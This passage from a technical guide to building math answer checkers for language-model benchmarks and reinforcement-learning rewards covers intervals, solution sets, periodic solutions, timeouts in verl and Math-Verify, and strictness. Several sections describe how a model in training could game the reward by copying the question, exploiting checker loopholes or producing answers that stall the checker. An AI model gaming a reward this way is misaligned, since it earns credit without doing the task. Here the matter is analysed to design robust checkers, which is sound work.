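| Form of a number | 6 1/64 | 6.015625 |
| Language and context | 1, 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Sets and lists | (1, 2), (3, 4) | {(1, 2), (3, 4)} |
| Choice of symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

One of the same two language models then assigned the affected problems to these classes. Differences in language were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation. Sets and lists have their own class, but the ranking understates how often they cause problems because some cases involving them are counted in other classes. For example, a checker has to recognize a list to match "1 and 3" with "1, 3", but this pair counts as a language difference. The pair 1 ± √19 and "1 + √19, 1 − √19" counts as a notation difference.

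Some of the example pairs are not strictly equivalent:

- 600/7 and 85.71 differ by a rounding error, as do 1.27% and 1.3%.
- 18.8° and 18.8 are the same angle only if the question asks for degrees. An angle of 18.8 radians is about 1,077°.
- x₁, x₂ and x¹, x² look alike, but the second pair normally means x and x².
- P(x) and p(x) are different functions if a problem uses both letters. The same caution applies to α, β and a, b.

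Xu and colleagues asked the language models whether each answer was "essentially correct" as a response to the question, which is a looser standard than equivalence. Their examples are good test cases, but anyone building a checker should first remove the pairs that it is meant to reject.

### Intervals and inequalities

The intervals [0, 1] and (0, 1) differ only at their endpoints. Wrongly including or excluding an endpoint can make an answer incorrect. For example, 0 is in the domain of √x but not of ln x. Testing random points will almost never reveal the difference, because one of them would have to be exactly 0 or 1.

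An exact test for whether two sets of numbers are equal checks that their symmetric difference, the numbers that belong to only one of them, is empty. For [0, 1] and (0, 1), the symmetric difference is {0, 1}, so the intervals differ. According to Hugging Face, Math-Verify uses this test along with direct equality, and also compares interval endpoints to a specified precision.

The Qwen2.5-Math grader doesn't distinguish round brackets from square ones. If both answers begin and end with a bracket of either kind, it strips the brackets, splits the rest at the commas and compares the pieces. It therefore accepts [0, 1] for (0, 1). A test suite can easily miss this fault. HKUST NLP's tests for DART-Math require [0, 3) and [0, 1] to differ, but a checker that ignores brackets would still pass because 3 is not 1. A test with two intervals that differ only in a bracket would catch the fault.

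The same set can also be written as a union in different ways. For example, (0, 2) ∪ (1, 3) is (0, 3), and {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} is {1, 2, 3, 4}. SymPy merges such pieces when it builds the union, and Hugging Face uses the second example to introduce Math-Verify. The company's old leaderboard grader could not match {1} ∪ {1, 4} with {1, 4}, and it could not parse (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞). Merging sometimes requires a calculation. For example, (−11, −10) ∪ {−√110} is (−11, −10) because −√110 is about −10.49, which lies in the interval.

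An inequality is another way to write an interval. The numbers with k < −5 are exactly those in (−∞, −5), so a checker can solve the inequality and compare the resulting sets. Math-Verify does this in only one direction by default:

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Default verdict |
|---|---|---|
| k < −5 | (−∞, −5) | Correct |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Wrong |

Hugging Face says this is deliberate. Suppose the problem is to solve 2k + 10 < 0. That inequality describes the same set as (−∞, −5), so a model could get credit by copying it from the question. In training, a model could learn to do this every time. The option `allow_set_relation_comp` permits comparisons in both directions.

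The order of the arguments in `verify(gold, answer)` therefore matters. The reference answer comes first, and swapping the two can reverse the result without causing an error. A similar rule applies to chains of equations. Math-Verify accepts a + 2z = 2z + a = 101 when the reference answer is 101, but rejects 101 when the chain is the reference answer.

The default protects against copying but also rejects k < −5, which is fully solved. A narrower rule would accept an inequality only if the variable stands alone and every other side contains only numbers. It would accept k < −5 and 1 < x < 2 but reject 2k + 10 < 0.

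Converting an inequality into a set also loses the name of its variable. STACK, an assessment system for university mathematics, makes the same conversion, and its *Equivalence* warns that a > 1 then counts as the same answer as x > 1. This rarely matters in a problem with one unknown, but if there are several, the checker should compare the names too.

The words joining inequalities also need care. "x < −1 or x > 3" means (−∞, −1) ∪ (3, ∞). Some people write "x < −1 and x > 3" for the same set, but read literally, this gives the empty set because no number satisfies both conditions. In "1 and 3", however, "and" only separates two values.

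### Reading and ordering a list

Before a checker can compare solutions, it has to split the answer into separate values. Commas usually separate the values but have other uses. In "1,234" the comma probably marks thousands, but it could separate 1 and 234. "3,14" is a list in English and a decimal in much of Europe. Xu and colleagues include 3.14 and 3,14 among their pairs, as well as (1,2,3) and (1;2;3). Replacing every comma with a decimal point would make the first pair match but corrupt most lists, so the checker has to apply the convention each problem uses.

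An answer with a ± sign also stands for more than one value. DART-Math rewrites 1 ± √19 as "1−√19, 1+√19" before comparing, and it turns {1 ± √5, −2} into three values. Two ± signs in one answer can be ambiguous. For example, (±1, ±2) may mean two points, if the signs change together, or four points, if they vary independently.

Once the values are separate, the checker needs a rule for whether their order matters. The cobi-inc grader always requires the same order, so it should reject "5, 3, 2" for the set {2, 3, 5}. DART-Math has a `compare_sets` option that ignores order, and one of its tests confirms that (2, 1) passes for (1, 2) with this option. If the answer is a point, that is a false positive, and models can swap coordinates by mistake.

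If a checker doesn't track answer types, several reasonable conversions can combine into an unreasonable one. DART-Math accepts "12,34" for "(12,34)", which helps when a model omits the brackets around a point. It also accepts {2, 1} for {1, 2} when it compares sets. But if a checker treats the bare list "1, 2" as equal to both the point (1, 2) and the set {2, 1}, there is no clear basis for rejecting the point (2, 1) when the correct answer is (1, 2).

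Some answers need both rules at once. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the reference answer is (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) and the model gives the same four pairs in another order. The checker has to ignore the order of the pairs but compare each pair coordinate by coordinate. If it also ignored the order inside each pair, it would accept (3,6) for (6,3).

Labels can determine how to order the values in an answer. For the reference answer "16, 3, 1, 1", a model might write "w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1". Deleting the labels makes the lists match, but only because the model happened to use the same order. "a=1, b=1, d=3, w=16" is equally correct but becomes "1, 1, 3, 16". Ignoring the order would fix this but would also let a model swap w and d. In another problem, two types of hotel room cost 240 and 210 yuan, and a checker that compares only the set of numbers would accept the prices swapped.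 It is safer to match values by label where both answers have labels, and to use the order in the question for the rest.

SymPy stores a column vector with entries −7, 16 and 5 as a matrix with three rows, but the parser may read (−7, 16, 5) as a tuple. Structural equality then fails because the two are different objects. DART-Math turns a column into a single row before comparing it, which keeps the entries in order. This is usually harmless, except when a question is about the difference between rows and columns. A checker should not flatten larger matrices, because a 2 × 2 matrix and a list of four numbers are different answers.

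### Missing, extra and repeated solutions

A model that finds only 1 + √19 hasn't solved x² − 2x − 18 = 0, because 1 − √19 is also a root. A model that gives an extra value is also wrong. For example, squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x gives x² − x − 6 = 0, which has the roots 3 and −2. Only 3 solves the original equation, because when x is −2 the left side is √4, which is 2. A model that answers "3, −2" hasn't checked the roots in the original equation, which is probably the step the problem was meant to test.

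A checker therefore has to look in both directions. The following function does this with any test for equal elements:

```
def compare_solutions(given, reference, equal):
    extra = [g for g in given
             if not any(equal(g, r) for r in reference)]
    missing = [r for r in reference
               if not any(equal(g, r) for g in given)]
    return extra, missing
```

The answer is correct if both lists are empty. If a model gives only 1 + √19, the function returns no extra values and one missing value, 1 − √19. The builder can supply the exact tests from the previous sections as `equal`, although this version treats an undecided comparison as a mismatch. A loose tolerance can hide a missing solution. If the solutions are 10,000 and 10,001 and `equal` treats them as the same, the single answer 10,000 matches both, and the function returns no missing values.

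Comparing the elements separately also avoids a problem with sets in SymPy. The sets {√(5 + 2√6)} and {√2 + √3} are equal, but SymPy stores their elements as different trees, so `==` returns False. The automatically generated results in STACK's *Sets* show a similar gap. The test accepts {−√2/√3} for {−2/√6}, but rejects the same numbers when each is the first entry of a pair inside the set. A test that works for single values may need checking again for nested ones.

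STACK reports missing and wrong elements separately. If the correct set is {1, 2, 3} and a student enters {5, 1, 2, 4}, the system lists 4 and 5 as wrong and 3 as missing. A checker that grades language models can log the same information even if its reward is only 1 or 0. Many missing values may mean that the models stop before finding every solution, or that extraction keeps only the last of several boxed answers.

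If the equation itself is available, the checker can do without a list of correct solutions for part of the work. STACK's *Asking students to solve equations* recommends substituting each answer into the equation. For 1 + √19 this gives

(1 + √19)² − 2(1 + √19) − 18 = 20 + 2√19 − 2 − 2√19 − 18 = 0.

Substituting the given values into the equation checks that each one is a solution but doesn't detect missing solutions. The empty set passes because it contains no wrong values, so STACK also compares the number of different solutions with the expected number. The values must be simplified before they are counted, because 1 + √19 and (2 + √76)/2 are the same solution. The main obstacle to using this method on existing problem sets is that someone would have to extract each equation from a question written in ordinary language.

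STACK's set test accepts {1, 2, 1+1} for {1, 2} and notes the duplicate. This is right for a set of solutions but wrong if a problem asks for roots with their multiplicity (the number of times each occurs). The roots of (x − 2)²(x − 3) are 2, 2, 3 and those of (x − 2)(x − 3)² are 2, 3, 3, but both lists give the set {2, 3}. For such problems, the checker has to pair the entries of the two lists one to one, with equal values in each pair.

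Even language-model graders can overlook a missing part of an answer. Xu and colleagues manually reviewed 200 of the answers that both of their language models had marked correct, and the only mistake they found was an answer with a missing component.

### Infinite families of solutions

The equation cos 2x = 0 has infinitely many solutions, which one can write as

x = π/4 + kπ/2, where k is any integer.

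The answer x = π/4 + kπ/2, where k is any integer, can also be written as two formulas, x = π/4 + kπ and x = 3π/4 + kπ. Even values of k in the single formula give the first of these, and odd values give the second. A checker can't show that the two answers are equivalent by subtracting one from the other, because one has a single formula and the other has two.

A checker can reduce both answers to finite lists:

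1. Find the period of each formula, which is the step from one solution to the next. Here the periods are π/2 for the short form and π for each part of the long form.
2. Find the smallest length that is a whole multiple of every period. Here that is π.
3. List all solutions from 0 up to but not including that length. Both forms give π/4 and 3π/4.
4. Compare the two lists as sets.

Each answer repeats its pattern outside this range, so if the two match within it, the infinite sets are equal. The method also accepts ±π/4 + kπ, since −π/4 + π is 3π/4, and it rejects π/4 + kπ alone, which misses half the solutions. It works whenever the periods have a common multiple, as they do in most school trigonometry.

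Models also use different letters for the integer, such as πk and nπ. STACK has a test that checks whether renaming variables makes two answers equal. Because it tries every way to pair the variables, it accepts at most four, which can be paired in 24 ways. The question's author can list variables that must keep their names, such as c in x = c + kπ, where c comes from the problem and k doesn't.

A checker that only renames the parameter won't match π/4 + kπ with 5π/4 + kπ, although they describe the same solutions with k shifted by one. Listing the solutions within one period, such as [0, π), gives π/4 for both, whatever the parameter is called. The checker must still treat k as an integer, which many answers don't state.

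### Equations that differ by a factor

The equations 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 and 4x + 8y + 2z = 38 describe the same plane. To compare them, a checker can move everything to the left side, which gives

A = 2x + 4y + z − 19 and B = 4x + 8y + 2z − 38.

Subtracting gives A − B = −2x − 4y − z + 19, which isn't zero, so the standard test marks the planes as different. But B is 2A, and multiplying an equation by a non-zero number doesn't change its solutions. The checker should therefore divide instead of subtract. A/B simplifies to the constant ½, so the planes are the same. For the wrong answer x + y + z = 0, the quotient still contains x, y and z.

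STACK uses this division test for equations. The Qwen2.5-Math grader allows for a factor of −1 but no other, so it rejects the second plane.

The test should also require the quotient to be nonzero. Moving all the terms of an equation that is always true, such as (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1, to one side and simplifying leaves 0. Dividing 0 by the reference gives 0, which is a constant, so a test that checks only for a constant quotient would accept this equation for any plane.

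The division test has the same weakness as comparing inequalities as sets: it can accept the unsolved problem as an answer. If a problem asks for the solution of 2x + 4 = 10 and the reference answer is x = 3, a response that just repeats the equation passes, because 2x − 6 is twice x − 3. The test suits questions that ask for an equation, such as that of a line or a plane. When the question asks for a value, the checker should require x to stand alone and compare the number on the other side.

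Division can also be too strict. STACK treats equations as equivalent only if their roots have the same multiplicity, so (x − 2)² = 0 and x = 2 count as different. So do x³ = 8 and x = 2, because x³ − 8 also has two complex roots, even though the equations have the same real solution. Whether either result is an error again depends on the question.

Dividing equations in pairs is not enough to compare systems of equations. The system x + y = 3, x − y = 1 has the same solution as x = 2, y = 1, but no equation in one system is a multiple of an equation in the other. STACK compares such systems with Gröbner bases, which rewrite a system of polynomial equations in a standard form. This comparison doesn't check that the student has solved the system, so it too would accept a copy of the question. Gröbner bases can also take a very long time to compute, even for systems that fit on one line.

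## Time limits and missing verdicts

Other calculations besides Gröbner bases can also take hours on a short input. A model in training can write almost anything as an answer, including formulas that no problem setter would choose, and one such answer can stall the checker. Every checker therefore needs a time limit, and its builder has to decide what to record when a check times out.

### What makes a check slow

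The expression 9^(9^9) is only a few characters long, but its exponent is 387,420,489, so its value has about 370 million digits and fills about 150 megabytes of memory. SymPy normally calculates a power of integers as soon as it builds the expression, so it can start computing this value before the checker compares anything. The value of 9^(9^(9^9)) would be too large for any computer to store.

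A power tower can stall a program even when the program doesn't need its value. Palalansoukî (2025) asked the simplifier in Lean, a proof checker, to confirm that the first entry of the list [x, 1] is x, where x was a power tower of four 999,999s. This is true for any x, but the process ran out of control, apparently because Lean tried to evaluate the tower.

Factorials grow quickly too. SymPy's plain-text reader interprets an exclamation mark after a number as a factorial, so a checker that passes it the text "1000000!" starts calculating a number with 5,565,709 digits, even if the exclamation mark was only punctuation. OSV's *CVE-2026-55254* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, describes a similar problem in NCalc, a formula evaluator for Microsoft's .NET platform. Very large factorials could keep the processor busy or start an endless loop. The entry classes this as a denial-of-service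 flaw because anyone able to submit a formula could stall the program.

Long trigonometric expressions can grow exponentially during simplification. Expanding the sine of a sum of two angles gives two terms, and each additional angle doubles the count, so 20 angles give 524,288 terms. SymPy's `simplify` tries many such rewrites and has no time limit of its own. *Fix to Issue Reported in Issue*, a change proposed for SymPy 1.13 after a user reported a hang, would have added one.

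A checker can hang while extracting the answer, before any algebra starts. Checkers often find answers with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. Some patterns can match the same text in many ways, and when a match fails, the program tries them all. For example, the pattern `(a+)+b` looks for groups of a's followed by a b. On a string of 30 a's with no b, the program can try about 537 million ways of dividing the a's into groups. A model that gets stuck repeating itself can produce such strings.

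### Coverage

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the checker returns a verdict at all:

coverage = (accepted + rejected) / all inputs

Crashes and timeouts count only in the denominator. Suppose a checker grades 1,000 answers with these results:

| Result | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 550 | 4 |
| Rejected | 20 | 376 |
| Crash or timeout | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

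The checker reached a verdict on 950 answers, so its coverage is 95%. It accepted 550 of the 570 correct answers it judged, or 96.5%. If the builder records every crash and timeout as "wrong", recall falls to 550/600, or 91.7%, and the number of false negatives rises from 20 to 50. A better equality test would not help with the extra 30, because the checker never finished comparing them.

When an answer is wrong, counting a crash or timeout as a rejection hides the failure. The log shows 396 correct rejections, but 20 of them are crashes or timeouts. Xin notes that a checker that crashed on every input would appear to have a false-positive rate of zero. Recall and coverage should also be reported separately, because a checker can do well on one and badly on the other. One checker in Xin's audit accepted every correct answer it judged but had a coverage of only 87.3%.

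Anyone publishing a benchmark score can account for missing verdicts by reporting the score as a range. Here the checker accepted 554 of 1,000 answers and returned no verdict on 50, so a complete run would give a score between 55.4% and 60.4%.

In training, every response needs a reward, and most libraries give 0 when the checker returns no verdict. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly four times and one check times out. GRPO turns the rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 into advantages of +0.58 for three responses and −1.73 for the fourth, even though it is also correct. If the same kind of formula times out repeatedly, the model will learn to avoid it.

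Leaving the fourth response out of the group would avoid this, since the other three rewards are equal and the model would learn nothing from the problem. But wrong answers that stall the checker would then go unpenalized, and a model could learn to produce them. A reward of 0 is the safer default if timeouts are rare and logged as timeouts.

### The missing time limit in verl

The training library verl shows how easily a time limit can fail. Math-Verify sets its limit with an operating system alarm. After a set number of seconds, the system sends the program a signal, and Python runs a function that interrupts the calculation. According to Python's *signal* documentation, this function always runs in the program's main thread. (Threads are parts of a program that run side by side and share its memory.) Trying to set the alarm from another thread causes an error.

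verl called Math-Verify from other threads, so the checks failed before they could compare any answers. The surrounding code ignored the error and returned a score of 0. Training could continue, but with every reward equal, GRPO had nothing to learn from.

In December 2025, yyDing1 (2025) proposed running the reward function in separate processes, citing a user's report that Math-Verify always returned 0 in verl's asynchronous mode. Each process has its own main thread, so the alarm works there. By February 2026, *Reward Loop* (Ding, 2026), in verl's documentation, listed this as an option called `remote`. Users had to select it, and the usual method still produced the error.

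A first fix to that route turned off Math-Verify's time limits for both parsing and comparison. This made checks work again, but MaxwellJryao, in *[reward] fix*, warned that a difficult or adversarial answer could now make a worker hang indefinitely. The proposed solution runs Math-Verify in four separate processes, restores its alarms, and has the caller wait no more than 30 seconds. After an automated reviewer recommended logging errors instead of ignoring them, MaxwellJryao added the logging.

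verl merged the second fix and lists both fixes in the release notes for version 0.8.0, from mid-2026. The first fix's title calls the original fault a "silent scoring failure", so anyone who trained with an older version should check whether their Math-Verify rewards were all 0.

The merged code still has weaknesses. It gives a score of 0 for a timeout or any other error, although it now prints a message for errors other than timeouts. The 30-second limit also includes time spent waiting for a free process. If 25 answers arrive together and the first 24 take five seconds each, the four processes take 30 seconds to check them. The last answer then times out before its check starts, even if that check would take only a millisecond.

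After 30 seconds, the caller stops waiting, but the process keeps running. Math-Verify's own alarm should normally have interrupted it by then. But according to Python's documentation, a signal such as this alarm may not interrupt a long calculation in a library written in C until the calculation finishes. SymPy can use such a library for large factorials. Four of these calculations could occupy all four processes and make every later answer time out.

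Running out of memory could do more damage. If the operating system kills one of the four processes, Python marks the whole group as broken and stops giving it work. The code in verl never creates a new group, so every later answer this worker handles would score 0.

A similar problem remains in the library's simplest reward manager, which scores answers one after another in the program that controls training, so one stuck check blocks the entire run. verl now offers a time limit for this manager, but it is off by default and uses the same kind of alarm. Outside the main thread, the manager runs the check with no limit and gives no warning.

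### Stopping a check reliably

The most reliable method is to run each check in a separate process and kill the process if it takes too long:

```
import multiprocessing as mp

def worker(check, given, reference, pipe):
    try:
        pipe.send(check(given, reference))   # True, False or None
    except Exception as error:
        pipe.send("crash: " + type(error).__name__)

def limited(check, given, reference, seconds=5):
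    receiver, sender = mp.Pipe(duplex=False)
    process = mp.Process(target=worker,
                         args=(check, given, reference, sender))
    process.start()
    sender.close()
    try:
        return receiver.recv() if receiver.poll(seconds) else "timeout"
    except EOFError:
        return "crash: process ended"
    finally:
        process.kill()
        process.join()
```

Both answers should be plain text, so that `check` parses them inside the process and the limit covers parsing too. The function distinguishes five outcomes: accepted, rejected, undecided, timeout and crash. The calling code must test whether the result `is True`, because Python treats the string "timeout" as true in an `if` statement.

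Starting a process for every answer is slow, since each new process may have to load SymPy again. The Python library Pebble keeps a group of processes running and replaces any that exceed the time limit. inclusionAI uses Pebble in AReaL with a limit of 15 seconds and records a timeout as 0.

A process can fill the machine's memory before it reaches its time limit. On Linux, the worker can set a memory limit with Python's `resource` module before it parses anything. An oversized calculation then fails with an error that the code above records as a crash.

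The verifiers library from the AI company Prime Intellect uses threads instead of processes. Its *MathRubric* has two documented time limits. A check that takes more than five seconds gets a reward of 0, and 120 seconds is the absolute maximum. Exceeding the 120-second limit logs a warning, but exceeding the five-second limit logs only a debugging message, which most programs hide by default, so a user could lose many rewards without noticing. Parsing errors also score 0.

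Some checkers try to avoid sending slow expressions to SymPy. The cobi-inc grader limits answers to two distinct letters partly for this reason. The grader also skips SymPy if the answers contain any of several patterns that might make it hang. In OpenAI's PRM800K code, the patterns include stacked exponents, exponents of two or more digits, and any exponent in brackets or braces. This blocks 9^9^9 but also harmless expressions such as x^10, which the grader can then match only as text. The patterns don't cover factorials.

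Estimating the size of a result is more precise. A positive integer power aᵇ has about b × log₁₀ a digits, so a checker can reject any power with more than, say, 10,000 digits without calculating it. This limit would block 9^(9^9) and allow 2^100, which has 31 digits. The builder should record a blocked expression as a missing verdict, since the checker hasn't compared it with anything.

Broad error handling can also hide timeouts. The cobi-inc comparison treats every error as "not equal". If a builder adds an alarm around it, the comparison catches the alarm's error and returns False, so the log shows a rejection instead of a timeout. Killing the process from outside avoids this.

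### What slow checks cost

Suppose a training step produces 1,024 answers, about 1% of them (10) reach a five-second limit, and each of the others takes 0.01 seconds. One worker needs

10 × 5 + 1,014 × 0.01 ≈ 60 seconds.

The 10 slow answers account for 50 of those seconds. If 64 GPUs sit idle until the rewards arrive, these answers waste about 53 GPU-minutes per step.

Four workers that take answers from a shared queue finish in about 15 to 18 seconds. At least one must check three slow answers, so the total can't fall below 15 seconds. The time can be much longer if the program divides the batch in advance, as verl's reward loop does. With 256 answers per worker, one worker could receive all 10 slow answers and need about 52 seconds, while the others finish in under three seconds. This is a realistic risk if responses to the same problem are adjacent in the batch, since they often contain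 similar formulas. Shuffling the answers before dividing them would reduce this risk. Ding also describes scoring each answer as soon as the model has written it, so that checking overlaps with generation.

A one-second limit would reduce the time for one worker to about 20 seconds, but it would also cut off checks of correct answers that take two or three seconds. To choose a limit, a builder can check a few thousand typical answers with a one-minute limit and record how long each accepted answer took. If almost none took more than two seconds, a five-second limit is generous.

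The limit may also apply to each operation rather than to the whole answer. Math-Verify has separate limits for parsing and comparison, and verl's function parses two texts and may compare several pairs of expressions. Checking a single answer can therefore take several times the nominal five seconds.

### Why the same answer can get different verdicts

A limit in seconds makes the verdict depend on how busy the machine is. A check that needs four seconds of processor time finishes within a five-second limit on an idle machine. If it shares a processor core equally with another program, it takes eight seconds and times out. The same correct answer could score 1 in a small test and 0 in a large training run.

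Adding threads can cause more checks to time out. In the usual version of Python, only one thread can run Python code at a time, and SymPy is written in Python. The verifiers library allows 50 threads by default. If 50 checks that each need 0.2 seconds start together, they share the processor and may all finish after about 10 seconds, past the five-second limit. Separate processes can use several cores, but running more processes than there are cores causes the same delay.

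Limiting processor time instead of elapsed time removes most of this effect, because a process uses no processor time while it waits for the processor. Python's `signal` module has a timer for this. The result still depends on the processor's speed, and the builder also needs a longer limit on elapsed time in case the process gets stuck waiting for something else.

Lean measures its work limit in "heartbeats", which count memory allocations, so the result doesn't depend on the machine's speed or load. But a single enormous calculation can do a lot of work between counts. In the discussion of Palalansoukî's tower, a Lean developer said the heartbeat limit should normally have stopped the process but apparently hadn't acted fast enough. SymPy has no comparable counter. For a published score, the simplest remedy is to rerun the timed-out answers on an idle machine with a longer limit, then report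 how many still have no verdict.

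## Deciding how strict to be

A checker that always judges equivalence correctly can still give full marks to an answer that only restates the problem. If a problem says "Compute 3/7 + 2/7" and a model answers "3/7 + 2/7", an exact equivalence test accepts the answer because it equals the reference answer, 5/7. Anyone building a checker therefore has to decide when the form of an answer matters, and the popular libraries differ widely on this.

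### The question as its own answer

Instructions such as "compute", "simplify", "factor" and "expand" ask for an expression that equals the given one but has a different form, so repeating the given expression as the answer always passes an exact equivalence test. For example, √76 is accepted in place of 2√19 when the problem asks for simplest radical form, and x² + 2x + 1 is accepted in place of (x + 1)² when the problem asks for factored form.

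Rounding is different because the reference answer may not equal the expression in the question. If a problem asks for 600/7 to two decimals, the reference answer is 85.71. An exact test rejects a response that just repeats 600/7, but a test with a loose tolerance accepts it.

A model can also get credit for copying on harder problems. SymPy's `simplify` evaluates integrals by default, and some parsers, including Math-Verify's, can read an integral sign. A model that has to find ∫₀¹ x² dx could copy the integral into its answer and leave the checker to compute the value, 1/3.

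To catch such answers, a checker has to test the form before SymPy simplifies anything. SymPy reduces 10/14 to 5/7 as soon as it builds the fraction, and after that nothing shows which one the model wrote. For fractions, a test on the cleaned text is enough:

```
import re
from math import gcd

def is_reduced_fraction(text):
    m = re.fullmatch(r"-?(\d+)/(\d+)", text)
    return (m is not None and int(m[2]) > 1
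            and gcd(int(m[1]), int(m[2])) == 1)
```

This accepts 5/7 and rejects both 10/14 and 3/7+2/7. It also accepts 1/2, so the checker still needs the equivalence test.

If the checker has the question, a cruder guard works for any kind of problem. The checker rejects an answer whose text appears in the question, unless the reference answer appears there too. That exception lets it accept correct answers to questions such as "Which is larger, 2/3 or 3/5?" The guard catches all the copies above, but a model can get around it by writing 2/7 + 3/7.

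### What each library enforces

| Checker | Unreduced fraction | If the reference is an integer | Round and square brackets | Order of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH normaliser | Rejects | Needs the same cleaned text | Must match | Must match |
| PRM800K | Rejects | Needs an integer | Must match | Must match |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Accepts | Accepts any value within the tolerance | Interchangeable | Must match |
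| DART-Math | Accepts | Allows only tiny rounding errors | Parser distinguishes them | Must match, unless the user turns on set comparison |
| Math-Verify | Accepts | Accepts a value that agrees to six decimals | Must match | Ignored in sets |

**The MATH normaliser** only compares text, so it enforces nearly every aspect of form. AG2's *is_equiv* lists the differences it ignores: units, fractions, square roots and superfluous LaTeX. The copy of the normaliser's code on Hugging Face rewrites 5/7 as `\frac{5}{7}` and "x = 5" as 5. It also converts 0.5 to ½ but no other decimal to a fraction, so it rejects 0.25 when the reference answer is ¼. It also rejects 1 + x when the reference answer is x + 1. The method works tolerably on MATH because that data set's reference answers follow fixed conventions, which a model can learn or read in the prompt.

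The PRM800K grader uses the form of the reference answer as a clue to what the problem requires. If both answers are single fractions, their text must match. A comment in cobi-inc's version explains that an unreduced fraction shouldn't count as correct. The code, also copied on Hugging Face, rewrites 5.0 as 5 before comparing, so the grader is less strict about whole numbers than its rule suggests.

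These rules can conflict. The grader turns "2 million" into "2 *10^6", evidently to match 2,000,000, but the integer rule then rejects the result because it no longer looks like an integer and the reference answer does. A strict grader can also make errors elsewhere. This one deletes the characters ² and ³, probably to clean up units such as cm². As a result, an answer of x² typed with that character is marked correct when the reference answer is x and wrong when it is x^2.

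**The Qwen2.5-Math grader** accepts the most. Besides its percentage rule and its tolerance, the copy on Hugging Face deletes commas before reading a number, so it accepts 12 when the correct answer is the list 1,2. One looser adaptation on Hugging Face rounds every number below 1 to two significant digits. According to a comment, this is for cases like 5.56 × 10⁻¹⁰, but negative numbers are also below 1, so this version accepts −1,249 for −1,234.

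**DART-Math** also uses SymPy to compare values, but with much tighter tolerances. In HKUST NLP's published tests, 0.5 must match ½ and 1001.5 must not match 1001.

Math-Verify has separate strictness settings for comparing expressions and for parsing LaTeX. Version 0.4.0 introduced strict and non-strict comparison modes, and according to Hugging Face's *Releases*, the non-strict mode can match expressions whose variables have different names. For rewards, Hugging Face recommends turning off the repair of malformed LaTeX commands and small formatting errors, so that the model has to write valid LaTeX. Even with both kinds of strictness on, Math-Verify accepts a correctly typeset but unfinished calculation, such as 3/7 + 2/7 for 5/7.

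### Six answers to compare

The next table gives each checker's verdict on the same six answers. The first four repeat the question, 10/14 is an unreduced result, and 2k + 1 is a correct general form for an odd number. The verdicts for the first three checkers follow from their code, and those for DART-Math and Math-Verify follow from their documented rules.

| Answer | Reference | MATH | PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math | DART-Math | Math-Verify, strict | Math-Verify, non-strict |
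|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/7 + 2/7 | 5/7 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| √76 | 2√19 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| x² + 2x + 1 | (x + 1)² | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 10/14 | 5/7 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2k + 1 | 2n + 1 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

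When the correct answer is 5/7, the PRM800K grader rejects 10/14, which only needs reducing, but accepts 3/7 + 2/7, which hasn't been added up. Its rule about reduced fractions applies only if each answer is a single fraction. The grader sends a sum of two fractions to SymPy instead, and the difference from 5/7 simplifies to 0. Its integer rule does reject some expressions copied from the problem, such as "3 + 2" for 5.

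The MATH normaliser rejects all four copies only because it rejects nearly everything that differs from the reference answer. It wrongly rejects 2k + 1 for the same reason. Ignoring variable names would fix that row, but the checker would then also accept πd² for πr², as an earlier section explained.

### Scoring a benchmark and rewarding a model

A strict checker lets few wrong answers through and enforces what the problem asked for, while a lenient one avoids penalizing a model for writing ¼ as 0.25 when the problem didn't ask for a fraction. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing checkers for training, suggests starting with the narrowest rule that still accepts every valid answer: exact matching for multiple-choice letters, a tolerance for floating-point results, and symbolic comparison only where an answer can take different mathematical forms. This advice is sound but hard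 to apply, because an answer such as 10/14 is valid for some problems and not for others.

How much each kind of error matters depends on whether the model can adapt to the checker. In a benchmark it can't, at least not during the test. A model that hasn't learned to copy questions will rarely copy them, so a lenient checker adds few false positives. But a strict checker can lower one model's score far more than another's because the models write their answers differently. It is therefore reasonable for benchmarks to compare values leniently and report separately how many answers had the requested form. Readers can combine the two numbers if necessary.

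A single loophole in the checker can spread during training. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem eight times. Seven attempts fail, and the eighth copies the question, which the checker accepts. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so GRPO gives the copy an advantage of +2.65 and each failed attempt −0.38. If the checker had accepted four of the eight attempts, the advantage of each accepted attempt would have been only +1. GRPO therefore reinforces copying most strongly on problems the model can't yet solve.

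False negatives in training do less harm if they follow a consistent rule that the model can learn. A checker that rejects 10/14 penalizes some correct calculations, but it also teaches the model to reduce fractions, and the rejections then stop. Stating the required form in the prompt helps the model learn this faster, and is even more important if the model would never use that form by chance.

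A model can learn to write reduced fractions if the checker requires them, but it can't learn much from a checker that rejects one of two equally normal ways to write the same answer for no visible reason. Strictness in training should therefore come from rules the builder chose, not from gaps in the parser.

Training environments tend to be strict. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes one that runs Math-Verify in strict mode by default and rounds to ten decimal places. Hugging Face's default protection against copied inequalities has the same purpose, but it covers only that kind of copying, so anyone who uses Math-Verify for rewards should add a test of the answer's form for "compute" and "factor" problems.

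The difference between the two uses may also shrink over time. Math-Verify is used for both training and benchmarks, so a model that learned to exploit a loophole in training could benefit from it on a benchmark too. *Equivalence Match* recommends testing every checker with both a near miss that must fail and a valid alternative that must pass. The copies in the table are good near misses.

### A separate test for each question

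STACK, the assessment system for university mathematics from the section on sets, lets the teacher decide how strict to be. STACK's *Answer tests* lists separate groups of tests for equivalence, form, numerical precision and units, among others. Each test returns true, false or "fail", which means the test itself didn't work. The result determines which test runs next, so a teacher can build a small decision tree for each question.

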